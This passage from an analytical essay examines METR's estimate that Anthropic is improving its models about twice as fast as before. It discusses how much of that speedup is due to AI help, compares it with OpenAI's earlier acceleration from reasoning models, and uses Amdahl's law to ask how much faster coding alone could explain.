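Other choices of method change the estimate a good deal. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

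The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Their scores rule out an explanation that the public models alone leave open, that scores jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and otherwise kept to the old trend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. The gain from moving to a larger model would happen only once, so on this reading the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

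METR's overall conclusion is more cautious than the measurement. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look larger than it is. But further automation could increase the pace.

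METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, guessing a share of about 80 percent. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training runs kept getting larger, but not at an increasing rate. It is still unclear how much of the acceleration came from having more compute for experiments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on research, training and its own use of Claude rose about fivefold in a year.

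Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because individual gains differ from the company's overall gain. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which raises labour acceleration to the power of 0.55, a true 12-fold uplift would make AI progress 3.9 times as fast, about twice what METR measured. Either the employees overestimate their gains or labour contributes less to progress than the rule assumes.

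METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that a shortage of new algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. If that is right, experiment compute limits progress at Anthropic less than many of the researchers quoted earlier expected. But METR changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed data, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that view from the public version.

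Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and show competitors how to go faster too. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promises a report with Anthropic's analysis in the following weeks.

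The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate of about 2, but substantial disagreement remained. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. It also reports that one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

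### OpenAI's earlier acceleration

OpenAI's published figures on its staff's use of agents mostly measure activity, and Epoch AI's estimates for the Codex repository concern only coding. METR's assessment does not cover OpenAI. But benchmark scores provide an outside measure of OpenAI's pace, and they show that it doubled too early for coding agents to have been the cause.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares the two companies in a comment on METR's assessment. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, which nostalgebraist attributes almost entirely to OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they too began rising about twice as fast.

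OpenAI's acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the overall trend accelerated by 90 percent from April 2024. METR's time horizon shows a 40 percent acceleration from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and names reasoning models as the cause.

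Coding agents were still too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with the change at OpenAI. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the change at Anthropic may have the same explanation as OpenAI's, large-scale training of reasoning models, which came later at Anthropic. That would account for the size and suddenness of Anthropic's change, whereas AI help with research would more naturally produce a gradual acceleration as the tools improve.

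Anthropic and METR partly agree. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in August that it was fairly confident the speedup of 2025 came from factors other than AI, but that AI had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown. For both claims to hold, AI help must have grown while the initial gains from the new training method were fading. This is possible, and METR saw data on reinforcement learning and on individual employees' contributions that might support it. But a reader with only the published scores cannot tell this apart from a single change in training methods whose benefits continued.

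METR's 80 percent figure therefore deserves less confidence than its estimate of the pace. If nostalgebraist is right, AI could be responsible for only a small share of the acceleration, even though Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before.

### What a doubled pace implies about coding

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, automated coding may seem to have already exceeded the low limit that Amdahl's law predicts. For a coding share of one half, that limit corresponds to an R&D speedup of 1.46 times by Greenblatt's rule. METR's central estimates imply an R&D speedup from AI of about 1.7 times.

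But the published figures leave a wide range of possibilities. The table below shows how large a share of the work coding must have been before AI if automating coding alone is to explain the speedup. The calculation starts with the part of the acceleration that came from AI, uses Greenblatt's rule to find the researcher uplift needed to produce it, and then uses Amdahl's law to find the coding share at which cutting coding time to zero would provide that uplift.

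| Anthropic's pace | AI's share of the acceleration | R&D speedup from AI | Researcher uplift needed | Coding share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 26% |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 3 | 80% | 2.6 | 5.7 | 82% |

The 20 percent in the top row only illustrates what a mostly non-AI explanation would imply. The required coding shares run from 26 to 82 percent, while published estimates of the actual share run from about 10 percent to more than 60 percent. At the low end of the required shares, faster coding alone could explain the speedup without violating Amdahl's law. At METR's central estimate, it could do so only if coding's actual share was at the top of the published range.

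The required coding shares are higher if part of AI progress comes simply from larger training runs. AI 2027's forecasters put that part at about half. If it continued at its old rate, as METR's finding on training compute suggests, the other half would have had to go 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall R&D speedup of 1.7. By Greenblatt's rule, that takes a researcher uplift of about 5, and coding would have to have been 80 percent of the work. On these assumptions, Amdahl's law implies that some of the gain almost certainly came from something other than faster coding.

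Such a gain would not be surprising, because AI has been doing more than coding at Anthropic. By the company's own rating in August, Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D work, and AI did at least large chunks of the task in more than 90 percent. If coding is anywhere near half of the work, AI must also be doing large parts of the rest, such as running experiments and analysing results. Often the same program does all of this. A researcher can ask Claude Code to write a test, start it, watch for crashes and plot the outcome in one session, so survey answers about the benefit of AI will cover the whole session.

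METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. They said it could not yet make very important contributions to model training on its own, though they described "signs of life". Assistance can include non-coding work that a superhuman coder need not do. For example, a researcher can save compute by asking Claude which of five planned experiments looks least promising and dropping that one.

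The hypothetical companies below show why the overall pace of progress isn't enough to determine how much automating coding alone speeds up research. In each, coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, and progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI. The last column gives the R&D speedup that would remain if AI did only the same coding.

| Effect of AI | Can code replace other work? | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup | From coding alone |
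|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 8 times faster, other work 1.6 times faster | No | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Coding 8 times faster, 1.6 times as many useful results from the same processors | No | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Coding 7 times faster | Yes, with an elasticity of one | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If code cannot replace other work, as in the top row, researchers gain a good deal from AI's help with reading, planning and analysis. Better coding tools could add little more, because even if coding took no time, the speedup from coding alone would rise only from 1.4 to 1.46. If code can replace other work with an elasticity of one, as in the bottom row, coding explains the entire speedup, and better coding tools could increase it without limit. An outsider who saw only the benchmark scores could not distinguish these companies.

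The middle row is harder to classify. Some of the additional results might come from AI agents stopping hopeless runs early, which requires judging results. Others might come from faster kernels and fewer bugs, which are benefits of better code. If automated coding itself lets a company run more experiments on the same processors, the limit of 1.46 is too low, because it reflects only the time researchers save.

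Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift is consistent with coding having a large effect, but it does not rule out other explanations for METR's estimate. He put the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5, although others at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's rule, this gives an R&D speedup of 1.7, which matches METR's estimate. But Kwa used Anthropic's code output from the second quarter, while METR measured progress up to October, by which time Anthropic reported producing several times as much code. His calculation also assumes that code can partly replace other work.

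Data on each stage of research would be more useful than a more precise figure for the overall pace. If AI's help with coding had grown while its help with choosing and interpreting experiments had not, the change in pace would nearly isolate the effect of coding alone. Anthropic could look for such teams or periods. METR saw measurements of AI's effect on parts of the process, but the public version doesn't give the acceleration, or the share due to AI, for any individual stage of model training.

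There may be little time left to make such a comparison, because as Claude takes over more non-coding work, the effect of automating coding alone becomes harder to infer from Anthropic's pace. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation perhaps following by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the earlier ones, which is doubtful if choosing research directions comes last.
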